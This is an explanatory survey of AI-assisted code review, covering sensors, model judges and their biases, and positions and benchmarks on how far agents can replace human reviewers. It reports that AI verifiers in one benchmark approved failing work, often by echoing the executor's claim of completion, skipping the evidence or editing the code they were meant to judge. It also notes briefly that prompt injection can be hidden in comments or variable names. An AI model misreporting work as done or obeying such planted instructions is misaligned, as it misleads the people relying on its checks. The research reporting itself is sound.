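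The same model may detect a fault in one run and miss it in the next. If one run had a 40 percent chance of missing a particular fault, two independent runs would both miss it 16 percent of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because runs of the same model are unlikely to be independent. A team that keeps every finding also gets the false alarms from both runs. Voting removes findings that only one run supports, but it can also discard a real fault that only one run detected. Repeated reviews can also annoy people, so Anthropic suggests a rule that later reviews of the same pull request report only Important findings.

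A judge that must answer yes or no gives a guess in the same form as a well-founded verdict. If it can also answer "uncertain", the team can send those cases to a person. Code Review's documentation describes a similar approach for the version developers run on their own machines. At low and medium effort, it reports only the findings it is most confident in, and at higher levels it may include less certain ones. Nowicki and Bhat instead set a rule in advance for doubtful cases, so a citation fails if the grader can't open the cited page.

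### Böckeler's two reviews of one codebase

The material and instructions given to a model can affect its review as much as the choice of model. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler describes two kinds of structural review of her dashboard. Both used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for excessive coupling, where parts of a program depend on each other so much that changing one forces changes to others.

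For the coupling review, the agent had a tool that counted the imports and calls between files. Böckeler's prompt told the agent to base its report on the tool's output and gave little guidance on what good structure looks like. Two of the agent's main complaints were about deliberate choices. One was the hub mentioned earlier, a "factory" that creates the application's components and connects them. The other was a single definition of the data format shared by the web pages and the server, which is a common way to keep the two in agreement. Böckeler found only one complaint somewhat interesting, about a file that exposed everything in the calculation folder to the rest of the program.

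For the modularity review, she used detailed instructions by the software architect Vlad Khononov, and the agent read the code itself. It found the three almost identical web routes. It also found that two pages requested data from the server in the same way, while an agent had written a separate version for the third. The factory contained authentication code that supplied mock data when a user was not logged in. This was a risky place for that code because a developer adding a new route could easily overlook it. The agent also noticed the factory and the shared data format, but recognised that both had a purpose.

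The repeated review described earlier, which found a problem the first run had missed, was a second run of this modularity review. This time the agent also had data from the coupling tool, and it pointed out many things the tool had missed.

She changed both the instructions and the material between the two kinds of review, so her experiment can't separate their effects. She was also the only judge of which findings were valid. Still, no model could have inferred from the coupling counts alone why she had built the factory.

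### Turning a judgement into a rule

When a review agent keeps making the same correct comment, a team can often replace that part of the review with a program. A post on the engineering blog dasith.me works through a C# example for an application divided into layers. One of the team's rules is that controllers, which handle web requests, must not use the database code directly.

The team begins with a prompt that lists several rules, including one that controllers must not depend on the infrastructure layer, which contains the database code. For every change, the model has to work out which layer each piece of code belongs to and trace its dependencies. This uses tokens, and the answer may vary even though the question has a definite answer. The team then writes an ordinary test with the NetArchTest library. The test checks every type in the controllers' part of the program for dependencies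 on the infrastructure layer. If it finds any, it fails with a list of the offending types and an explanation of the rule, so that the agent can fix them.

The team can now delete the rule from the prompt and tell the model not to check the direction of dependencies. The model still reviews what the test can't check. For example, a function in the business layer might be named after a database column, which ties the function to the database without creating a forbidden dependency. The post leaves it to the gate or a person to decide whether a violation is a justified exception.

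The post recommends that the test block a merge immediately, while the model's comments stay advisory until the team trusts them. In an old codebase with many violations, the test can block only changes that increase the number of violations.

Some teams turn repeated findings into written instructions. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* course, a mistake goes into CLAUDE.md the second time a review flags it. For repeated mistakes, such as an agent writing user data into logs, Osmani suggests either an explicit rule in that file or a "hook", a script that the coding tool runs automatically at a set point. The written rule is quicker to add, but a model has to interpret it, whereas the hook is computational.

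### Reports, research answers and customer replies

A model can judge written work, which has no compiler, against a list of scoring criteria called a rubric. Nowicki and Bhat had an agent write a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The task named seven topics, and the grader's rubric defined adequate coverage of each. For every citation, the rubric also required checking that the page opened, that the quotation appeared there word for word, and that the quotation supported the claim.

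The grader rejected the first draft for two reasons. The brief discussed demand charges, which are fees based on a site's peak power use, without giving a figure. It also cited a news site for a charging company's net loss, although the rubric required an annual or quarterly report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The agent added the figure and found a document on the regulator's website, but the grader rejected the document because it was a press release the company had filed there. The third draft passed about 13 minutes after the start.

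The grader made the second rejection because the rubric already distinguished between a press release and a formal report. The task alone would not have justified it. Part of the rubric needs no judgement, since an ordinary program could open each page and search for the quotation, but only a person or a model can decide whether the quotation supports the claim.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that in the company's internal tests, this method raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. One customer uses it to score drafts against its editorial principles and the user's own style, and returns only those that pass.

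Rubrics are hard to keep specific. Anthropic's sample rubric for a financial model requires that long-run growth not exceed that of the whole economy, which a grader can check. But it also requires "reasonable" growth assumptions, which leaves the grader to supply its own standard.

For agents that answer customers, IBM's documentation suggests criteria such as following eligibility procedures, citing official policy documents, writing dates in a standard format and covering all required topics. The overall score is the average of the criterion scores. Suppose each criterion is pass or fail, and the shop's agent promises a refund to an ineligible customer. If the reply meets the other three criteria, it scores 75 percent. A team that uses such a score as a gate should make the important criteria mandatory instead of averaging them with the date format.

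### Known biases of model judges

Model judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested seven judges for nine biases and defines most of the biases in the table. The examples are hypothetical.

| Bias | What the judge tends to favour | Possible effect in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Position | An answer in a particular place, such as first | It prefers whichever of two repairs it reads first |
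| Verbosity | A longer answer | It scores a padded customer reply above a short, clear one |
| Authority | A claim attributed to an expert | It accepts unsafe code with the comment "approved by security" |
| Bandwagon | The majority's opinion | It drops a finding because earlier reviewers praised the change |
| Sentiment | A particular emotional tone | It scores a cheerful reply above a neutral one |
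| Self-preference | Its own output | It prefers a repair that it wrote itself |
| Fluency and formatting | Polished presentation | It overlooks an error in a well-written report |

Position bias can reach 10 to 15 percentage points, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. The guide also recommends that the judge write a detailed rationale before its verdict, so that it relies less on the order of the answers. This bias matters more when a judge chooses between several versions of a program than when a review agent reads a single pull request.

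The other biases vary between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Some judges penalised filler but still rewarded more complete answers. Judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. These were older models, so a team can't assume that its current judge has the same biases, or that it has none. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found position, verbosity and self-preference biases in models that judge images as well as text, and verbosity had a stronger effect than position.

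*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling an LLM judge who wrote an answer could bias its verdict in either direction. A team can avoid this by hiding the author's identity from the judge.

A judge's written rationale may not correct its preference for polished writing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which judges chose eloquent but less accurate answers and then justified the choice by praising the style. It also cites a study in which model judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, while people did not. An agent that reports a doubt about its work could therefore score lower than one that hides it, unless the rubric counts stated doubts as useful information.

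## Three views on how much human review sensors can replace

All three views accept some use of sensors and keep some decisions for people. They disagree mainly about ordinary changes that have passed every sensor and have no unresolved comments from review agents. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, would usually merge such a change without asking anyone. Böckeler would first consider how likely the change is to be wrong, how much harm it could do and how easily she would notice. Several large open-source projects would still require a person to read it.

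### Ending mandatory review for most changes

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) starts from four goals of code review that an earlier study identified at Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing standards, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He adds security as a fifth, and argues that agents can now serve all five more cheaply than people can.

A human reviewer mostly reads the changed lines. An agent can also read the full files, the test suite and each function's history, then write a fix and run the tests. Linters already enforce formatting, and models can also enforce naming conventions and customary library use. An agent can check for known classes of security weakness more systematically than a developer reviewing ad hoc. It can also write explanations and update the documentation at every merge, which Monperrus considers more reliable than comments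 from a busy colleague. He gives no separate argument for team awareness.

He then argues that people who approve agents' code provide only the appearance of assurance. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines with errors that show up only when someone runs the tests or traces data through the program. A reviewer with no time for real scrutiny sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it. Faster agents lengthen the queue, which leaves even less time for each change. A company that keeps mandatory review therefore loses much of the agents' speed without getting real review.

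His last argument is about the time that human review takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and changes routinely wait more than a day. As agents find more defects, fewer remain for a person to find, but the review takes that person just as long. Monperrus believes that the benefits no longer justify the time and delay, though he doesn't estimate the benefits. He also exaggerates when he calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic. The reviews described earlier took 20 minutes, which is still much less than a day, and their findings varied.

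In his proposed workflow, agents sign off on small features, bug fixes, dependency updates and restructuring, using test coverage, security scans and written reasoning. People still approve high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. They also handle changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen. This last exception could be large. The shop's discount change looked routine, but the agent had guessed the rule for the expiry date instead of asking.

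Monperrus answers five objections:

- Models can miss defects and approve anyway. He would require several independent agents to agree, and train them to say when they don't know.
- A model may overlook the same vulnerabilities that it tends to write. He would use specialised security models for that part of the review.
- Architecture needs human judgement. He would move it to design documents and dedicated reviews, since studies find that reviewers of pull requests mostly comment on surface matters.
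- Someone must answer for ethical consequences, such as a change in data collection that violates users' privacy. He assigns this to requirements work and monitoring after release, with a person deciding the cases that agents flag.
- An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name, which is called prompt injection. He concedes that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers don't have this weakness.

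The replies on architecture and ethics hold only if the organisation does that other work. The concession on prompt injection matters most for projects that accept code from strangers.

Monperrus reports no new experiment. His main evidence of agents' ability is SWE-bench, a set of real software issues. The share resolved by the best systems rose from under 2 percent to over 70 percent by late 2025. Agents have improved since, so the age of the figures does not weaken his case. But SWE-bench measures whether agents can write fixes, not whether they can find faults in someone else's change. He also cites a Microsoft paper which concluded that reviews do not find deep bugs, though he says the same paper found that the value of review lies in knowledge transfer and easier maintenance. He admits that informal conversation may decline without review, and suggests pair programming and mentoring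 to preserve it.

In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, a developer who runs a similar pipeline accepts most of this argument, including the end of human line-by-line inspection, but objects to treating human judgement as an exception. For every change that matters, someone must decide what "correct" means before an agent can check it. In the developer's example, a review agent found an unverified claim and a misattributed statistic in two blog posts, but left a person to decide on an honest correction. This example is weaker than the general point, because agents can also correct such errors. In the charger brief described earlier, the agent found replacement sources itself, although a person had written the standard they had to meet.

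### Sending people where judgement matters

Böckeler thinks a harness should direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily aim to eliminate it. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, she compared her sensors with a list of failures she had seen in coding agents. Computational sensors reliably found duplicate code, missing test coverage and style violations. Models could partly detect redundant tests and brute-force fixes. Neither kind reliably detected some of the more serious failures, such as a misdiagnosed problem, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. These were her judgements in April 2026, not measurements, and newer models may do better.

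She also describes what experienced developers bring to a codebase without writing it down. They have absorbed its conventions and suffered from needless complexity. They know which shortcuts the business has chosen to tolerate and what the team is trying to achieve. Their names are on the commits, and working at human speed gives them time to notice that something is wrong. An agent may not know which conventions the system depends on and which are only habits. Teams can write some of this into guides and sensors, but that takes a lot of work, and she doubts they can capture all of it.

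She therefore decides how much to review by considering three things, which she explained in the SE Radio interview:

- Probability: how likely is the agent to make a mistake, given the model, the tools and the state of the code?
- Impact: is this a throwaway prototype or a critical business process?
- Detectability: how easily would she see that something had gone wrong?

In the shop, a mistake in the discount change could affect every order with a code. Customers who paid too much would probably complain, but those who paid too little might not, so undercharging would be harder to detect.

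Depending on the answers, Böckeler might read every line or just check the sensors. For low-risk work, her practice can therefore look much like Monperrus's, but he relies on agents and preset thresholds to decide when a person is needed, whereas she relies on the judgement of a developer who knows the system. She thinks many developers have not practised this skill enough. She says the best quality analyst she has worked with was a former recruiter who understood the whole system and, on hearing that a change affected the database, knew what to test.

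In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler suggests using sensors to help decide what to review, for example by paying more attention to a changed file if ten or more others call it. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to review every AI-written test. One of her colleagues is instead trying to write broad tests as pairs of inputs and outputs that a person can read quickly. After her experiment, Böckeler trusted the agents' work more, but she did not think sensors could replace people entirely. She also worried that clean sensor reports could create a false sense of security.

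Her colleague Cecilia Geraldo is blunter about line-by-line reading in Thoughtworks' *The code review is dead... long live the code review*. She argues that if an agent writes 500 lines in five seconds and a person needs half an hour to review them properly, reviewers will approve without reading or argue about style. She proposes that engineers set limits before the agent starts and use review to check architecture, safety and whether people agree on the aim. The team would also occasionally read parts of the agents' code together, to understand the system rather than to find bugs.

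This approach requires a team to know which code matters, but Thoughtworks' *Where does the rigor go* warns that code that processes billions of dollars can look like any other code. Senior engineers therefore have to identify which parts of the codebase carry which business risks.

A team also needs to know what its reviewers contribute, or it can't easily tell where their time would do the most good. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports on a June meeting of senior technologists at which nobody could cite data on how many defects manual review catches, and it advises organisations to measure this. One participant was willing to outsource everything except the acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet.

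The number of defects found may also be the wrong measure of human review. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes the developer David Poll, who thinks the main purpose of review is to decide whether a change should be part of the product. Fowler thinks it is mainly for keeping the codebase healthy.

### Reading and answering for every change

Matteo Collina, who chairs the Node.js technical committee, lets AI write fixes and features but reviews every change himself. He explains why in Adventures in Nodeland's *The Human in the Loop* (2026), a reply to a developer who had built a market analysis tool in two hours without reading any of its code. When Collina reviews a security fix, he checks whether the tests pass, but he also asks whether the fix closes the route of attack and whether a better one exists. He has sometimes shipped contributions he did not fully understand, and found their bugs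 harder to fix. He believes he would no longer be responsible for what he ships if he stopped reviewing it.

Ronacher (2026) makes the related argument in *The Final Bottleneck* that if machines can't bear responsibility, the people who answer for their output must be able to understand it. Agents make this harder. A reviewer could traditionally ask the author why the code worked as it did, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that once an agent's session ends, there is no colleague left to ask. The developer who gave the agent its task may know little more than the reviewer.

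Responsibility doesn't always require inspection. A factory can answer for cloth that no manager has examined. Ronacher considers this comparison but says he doesn't know how software would make the same shift. Arguing that people should read all code therefore also requires claiming that nobody can responsibly answer for code they haven't read. Monperrus accepts something close to this claim for regulated code but not for a routine dependency update.

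Several open-source projects have written rules that make humans responsible for AI-generated code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all such code, take full responsibility for it and sign a statement that they have the right to contribute it, which an agent may not sign. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the document followed a 2025 meeting at which kernel maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable.

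LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, requires contributors to read all AI-generated code and text before asking anyone else to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it. The main reason is the burden on maintainers, who are left to do the checking when someone submits unread output. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* says that nuisance contributions had increased during 2025. The rules ban agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains certain build files. LLVM also treats a proof from an automatic checker as strong evidence of a change's value, but does not let computational sensors replace the human author.

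The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the main repository of the Rust programming language, goes further and requires contributors to find a willing reviewer before submitting AI-written code. The contributor and reviewer must both commit to understanding the code fully. AI reviews are only advisory. A team may allow some code to merge without any review, but it may not count an AI review as a human one.

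That combination makes more sense if finding bugs is not the main purpose of review. Nelson, who wrote the original policy, says in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) that much of the work is deciding whether a change is a good idea. The Rust project also wants its members to have a mental model of the code. A polished pull request used to be a sign that its author understood the work and might stay to help, but it no longer is.

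These projects handle the growing volume partly by accepting less code. If more than half of the changes merged in a six-week period are AI-created, Rust's policy stops further AI-created changes for at least ten days and until their share falls below half. Ronacher says another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. A company whose customers want more features may find it harder to accept less code.

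Some of the projects' reasons also apply mainly to contributions from strangers. But the computer company Oxide has similar rules for its own staff. Engineers must review AI-generated code themselves before asking a colleague to, and an AI review does not replace a human one. Oxide bases these rules on responsibility, rigour and trust between colleagues. It also asks engineers not to regenerate code wholesale in response to comments, because the reviewer could no longer follow what had changed. Staff who use AI for technical documents must verify that the documents are correct.

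Human approval is possible even with heavy use of agents. *Agentic process evidence* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in April that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. He didn't say there how closely they read it.

### The points in dispute

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used AI models to label passages from articles and Reddit discussions, then worked out by hand how practitioners think review works. Of the 67 causal relationships they identified, only three were contested. Two were the effects of fully automated review on code quality and on security. The third was whether review policies slow teams down, which seemed to depend on whether a policy covers every change or only important ones. These findings describe opinions, but they help show which disagreements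 evidence could settle.

The views part on five questions:

- **How much do sensors and people each catch?** Monperrus thinks agents find deep faults better than people do, while Collina says he catches code that looks right and isn't. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, one source credits a review tool with finding about 82 percent of planted bugs. Another says automated review catches style problems but misses faults that appear only under load.
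- **Do several checks make up for what each one misses?** Monperrus's plan depends on agents that fail in different ways. The Rust Project advises reviewers not to rely on the model that wrote a change as its only reviewer.
- **Can a check recognise the wrong goal?** Böckeler says correctness is beyond any sensor if nobody clearly specified what they wanted. Monperrus leaves such cases to people, but someone or something has to recognise them first.
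- **What happens in practice?** Monperrus expects human approval to become a formality, and some teams have already dropped mandatory review. Yet in Agarwal and colleagues' sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 towards the human-written rate, a steady 14 percent or so, by early 2026. The result on independent review is less clear, because it depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.
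- **What else does review provide, and can a team get it another way?** Nelson and Collina value the understanding that comes from reading a change and deciding whether to accept it. Geraldo would build that understanding through pair programming and shared reading, and Monperrus through generated explanations, pairing and mentoring.

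## How many errors sensors and human reviewers catch

A fair comparison would give review agents and people the same changes, some faulty and some sound, with an independent record of every fault. None of the studies in this section does all of this. Most measure either agents or people, and most include only faulty work, so they give a miss rate without a false alarm rate. They also differ in what counts as a fault. Some researchers use problems a reviewer once raised, some use bugs a developer later fixed, and some plant faults themselves.

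### Review agents and the problems that people raised

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, used human reviewers' comments as the answer key. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, appeared in March 2026 and covers 184 open-source pull requests. Two reviewers can describe the same bug in different words, so the researchers did not compare the text of the comments. They turned each human comment into a test instead:

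1. A model discarded comments that raised no checkable problem, such as questions and praise. This reduced 1,313 comments to 595.
2. A model wrote a test for each remaining comment. The test had to fail on the code that the reviewer saw and pass on the code after the author fixed the problem.
3. A coding agent read the human comment and revised the code without seeing the test. If the revision failed the test, the researchers dropped the comment. This left 234 comments.
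4. To score a review tool, the researchers gave the same coding agent the tool's comments instead. If the revision passed the test, the tool got credit for the problem.

In one case, a human reviewer noticed that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on the malformed input `[1]` instead of rejecting it. The test checks that the function returns "false" for that input. OpenAI's Codex described the bug in quite different words, but the revision based on its comment passed the test.

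| Review tool | Comments per pull request | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| All four together | | 41.5% |

The paper lists a score of 100 percent for people, but they could not have scored anything else, because step 3 removed every human comment that did not lead to a passing revision. If the human reviewers overlooked a bug, c-CRAB has no test for it, and an agent that finds it gets no credit.

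The tests can also reject a comment that identifies the right problem. In one pull request, a database field could hold only 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it, so the revision failed the test. That test, like about 82 percent of them, inspects the source code instead of running it. On the 42 tests that run the code, three of the four tools scored 38.1 percent.

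The tools did best on functional errors and unusual inputs, and worst on design and documentation. Design comments often depend on a project's own conventions, which Böckeler says experienced developers know but don't write down. The 41.5 percent figure is therefore a better measure of how often the tools raise the same issues as human reviewers than of how many bugs they find. It also comes from tools that ran on models from early 2026 or earlier.

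### Review agents and known bugs

Agents score much higher on a newer benchmark that counts only bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. Half were pointed out by a human reviewer and fixed by the pull request's author before the merge, and the rest were reported and fixed afterwards. Models did most of the filtering, but the researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

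Each agent received the change, its description and a copy of the project from the time of the change. It could search and run the code, but nobody told it that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether any of the first five findings described the known bug.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught before the merge | Bugs that people found after the merge |
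|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Overall, Opus 5 found 71.9 percent of the bugs, compared with 47.7 percent for Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. A review with Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

In the paper's benchmark, human reviewers caught 50 percent of the bugs, but this is also because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs found before and after the merge. The larger pool of candidates was split almost evenly too, but it left out bugs that nobody ever found, and some of the bugs found after the merge may have come from changes that nobody had reviewed closely.

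The two columns are more informative than the overall score. Opus 5 found almost two-thirds of the bugs that had reached the main code, but it missed a fifth of those that a human reviewer had caught. Replacing the reviewers with Opus 5 would therefore have kept many of the merged bugs out of the main code, but let in some that the reviewers had stopped.

Monperrus thinks agents find deep faults better than people do, and results from Yang and colleagues partly support him. After adjusting for other differences between the changes, they found that agents did better on severe bugs and reliability problems, while people did better on maintainability. But agents did worse on large changes and on bugs not visible in the changed lines.

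The agents also did worse on private code. Their performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 more tasks built from two very large repositories at one company. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. Training data may explain some of the rest, because it could have included the open-source projects and their later bug fixes, but not the private code.

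Across six leading models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs and commented on it in 80.2 percent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only 8 percent of their steps. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request both described what the code was supposed to do. Opus 5 ran code more often than the GPT models did, and this sometimes helped. While reviewing a change to a video downloader, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on them, and reported that the program handled only two of the nine livestream pages it tried.

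A November paper, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. The best systems it tested detected only about a third of 174 known bugs. However, the models were older, and they could not use tools or run code in the setups the researchers designed themselves. All of the bugs had also gone undetected until after the code was merged.

GPT-5-mini scored almost the same in both studies, finding 33.7 percent of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4 percent of the after-merge bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The match may be partly luck, since the model had tools in only one study, but it suggests the benchmarks are about equally hard. If so, most of the difference between a third and 72 percent comes from newer models and from including bugs that human reviewers had already caught.

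Both teams advise against relying on agents alone. Yang and colleagues' advice carries more weight because they tested stronger agents. They would let a change merge without human review only when it is narrow and a mistake would do little harm.

### False alarms and unwanted comments

A review agent can find more bugs by commenting on more things, but someone then has to deal with the extra comments. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares several review agents on a collection of known problems, which people either raised themselves or confirmed after an AI raised them. The first column of the table below shows the share of known problems each agent found, and the second shows the share of its comments that matched a known problem.

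| Review agent | Known problems found | Comments that matched a known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% |
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 12–20% | 25–38% |
| Codex | 5% | 28% |

OpenCodeReview's developers ran this comparison, which is a reason for some caution about its favourable position in the table. The trade-off is still clear among the other agents.

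A comment that matches no known problem may still be correct. Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand and judged 84 percent of them useful, although most matched no human comment. The sample came from only six pull requests.

The usefulness of a tool's comments is a poor guide to how many bugs it misses. In Pereira and colleagues' test, AI judges rated 78 percent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1 percent of the known bugs.

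*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6 percent of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5 percent of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions were presumably wrong or trivial. But people may also find it harder to ignore a colleague than a program, so the gap does not measure accuracy directly.

None of these figures is a false alarm rate, and the bug benchmarks can't provide one, because every change in them contains a known bug. In Wynter's experiment, agents working alone usually changed even the correct pull requests. But those agents had instructions to fix whatever they found, so the result may not apply to a reviewer that only comments.

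### How well AI graders agree with experts

In both bug benchmarks, an AI judge decides whether a comment describes the known bug, so the scores depend partly on the judge. Pereira and colleagues compared one such judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three experts. Each expert sorted 60 review comments into those that identified the known bug, those that made another valid point, and noise. The experts were grading written comments, although they had to understand the code to do it.

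The judge agreed with the majority of the experts on 71.7 percent of the comments. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 would be complete agreement. This comparison may slightly overstate the judge's performance, because a majority verdict is usually steadier than one person's opinion. The judge also passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an individual expert, but only with an allowance for the higher cost of experts.

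The judge agreed with the three experts about as much as they agreed with each other. But the experts didn't agree very much, so no grader could have agreed with all three. When three different models judged the same comments, they mostly agreed on which review agents were better, but not on how good the agents were.

Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. Yang and colleagues' judges only had to decide whether a finding matched a known bug. On 40 reviews that both the judges and the researchers labelled, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.89. A team that wants a dependable grader should therefore give it questions that experts would answer the same way.

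### AI verifiers that approve failing work

A review agent that acts as a gate must accept or reject the work, not just list possible bugs for someone else to judge. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in May, tested AI models in this role. It divided each task among three agents and used operating-system permissions to keep their roles separate. A planner read the full requirements. An executor wrote and ran the code but saw only a short brief and the planner's messages. A verifier read the requirements, the code and the executor's logs, then approved or rejected the work. A fixed program graded the result independently.

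When the verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the fixed grader, they approved it 49.4 percent of the time. The rate was 36 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The verifiers rejected less than 19 percent of the work that passed the grader, so they were more likely to approve bad work than to reject good work.

Verifiers often gave no verdict. If the 942 missing verdicts count as refusals to approve, the miss rate falls from 49.4 to 22.3 percent. The lower rate applies to a gate that blocks a change until it receives an approval, while the higher rate is a better guide for a team that reruns the verifier until it returns a verdict.

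The researchers examined 384 wrong approvals. Some verifiers, most often Haiku, had approved the work without looking at the evidence. Others, most often Gemini, had repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. Some had started editing the code instead of judging it. In a separate experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash played every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

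These were small, cheap models, and the verifier could not run the code. A stronger model with tools would probably do better. The results are most relevant to a team that wants to save money by using a small model for the final check.

Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with human participants. People working alone took a median of 11 minutes and 6 recorded actions. People working with two agents took 3 minutes and 2 actions, and many of them did little more than approve and submit. The work received a passing verdict in 16 of these 17 sessions, although the fixed grader gave it an average of only 79 percent of the available marks. That average doesn't show how many submissions failed, so it can't give a miss rate for people. But people were at least as lenient as the AI verifiers.

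### People looking for faults

The highest figures for human review come from formal inspections, a much slower process that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members of a small team prepared separately, met under a trained moderator, worked through written checklists and verified every repair. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80 percent of errors before testing began. Few teams now do anything like this for an ordinary pull request.

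Research on modern code review, including the 2015 Microsoft paper by Czerwonka and colleagues that Monperrus cites on deep bugs, reports more modest results. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which only 15 percent of the changes that reviewers prompted affected how the program worked. The rest concerned matters such as structure and documentation. This figure indicates what reviewers spend their time on, but it doesn't measure how many bugs they miss, because a reviewer who catches every problem in a change with one bug and ten awkward names will still comment mostly on names.

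*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent measurement of people checking an agent's code. It asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the last two, it had a "silent" defect that the checks missed, such as a mishandled unusual case. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

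Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and missed the other 43 (61 percent). In 34 of those misses, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but there were only seven people in the advanced group. The rate also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Experienced professionals who knew the codebase might do better still, although they would also have to read much larger changes.

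By contrast, participants readily noticed the defects that made a check fail. This fits Böckeler's worry that clean sensor reports could create a false sense of security. The experiment doesn't prove that the passing checks caused the misses, because no group worked without checks. A failed check may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that no check caught when a check had failed on the previous task, and 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between the two.

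Other experiments show that people review code differently when they know, or think they know, who wrote it. Khojah and colleagues showed 32 practitioners human-written code and labelled some of it as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60 percent longer when it was complex, but there was no sign in their eye movements that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code to make the task realistic but did not count how many of them the practitioners found.

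Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between paired security fixes. AI models had written all the fixes, but the researchers told participants that a human had written one in each pair. Most participants ignored the label, but some then switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that the label was the reason.

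It is less clear whether AI help makes people better at finding faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an automatic review found no more of the planted issues than reviewers who worked without one. ChatGPT wrote the automatic reviews and, on average, missed more than half of those issues. Kamalı and colleagues summarise earlier evidence that AI help leads people to report more minor problems but not more serious ones. Today's agents find far more issues than ChatGPT did in the 2024 experiment, so their reviews might help more. But a reviewer who spends time on an agent's list has less time to look for issues the agent missed.

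### People and a classifier approving actions

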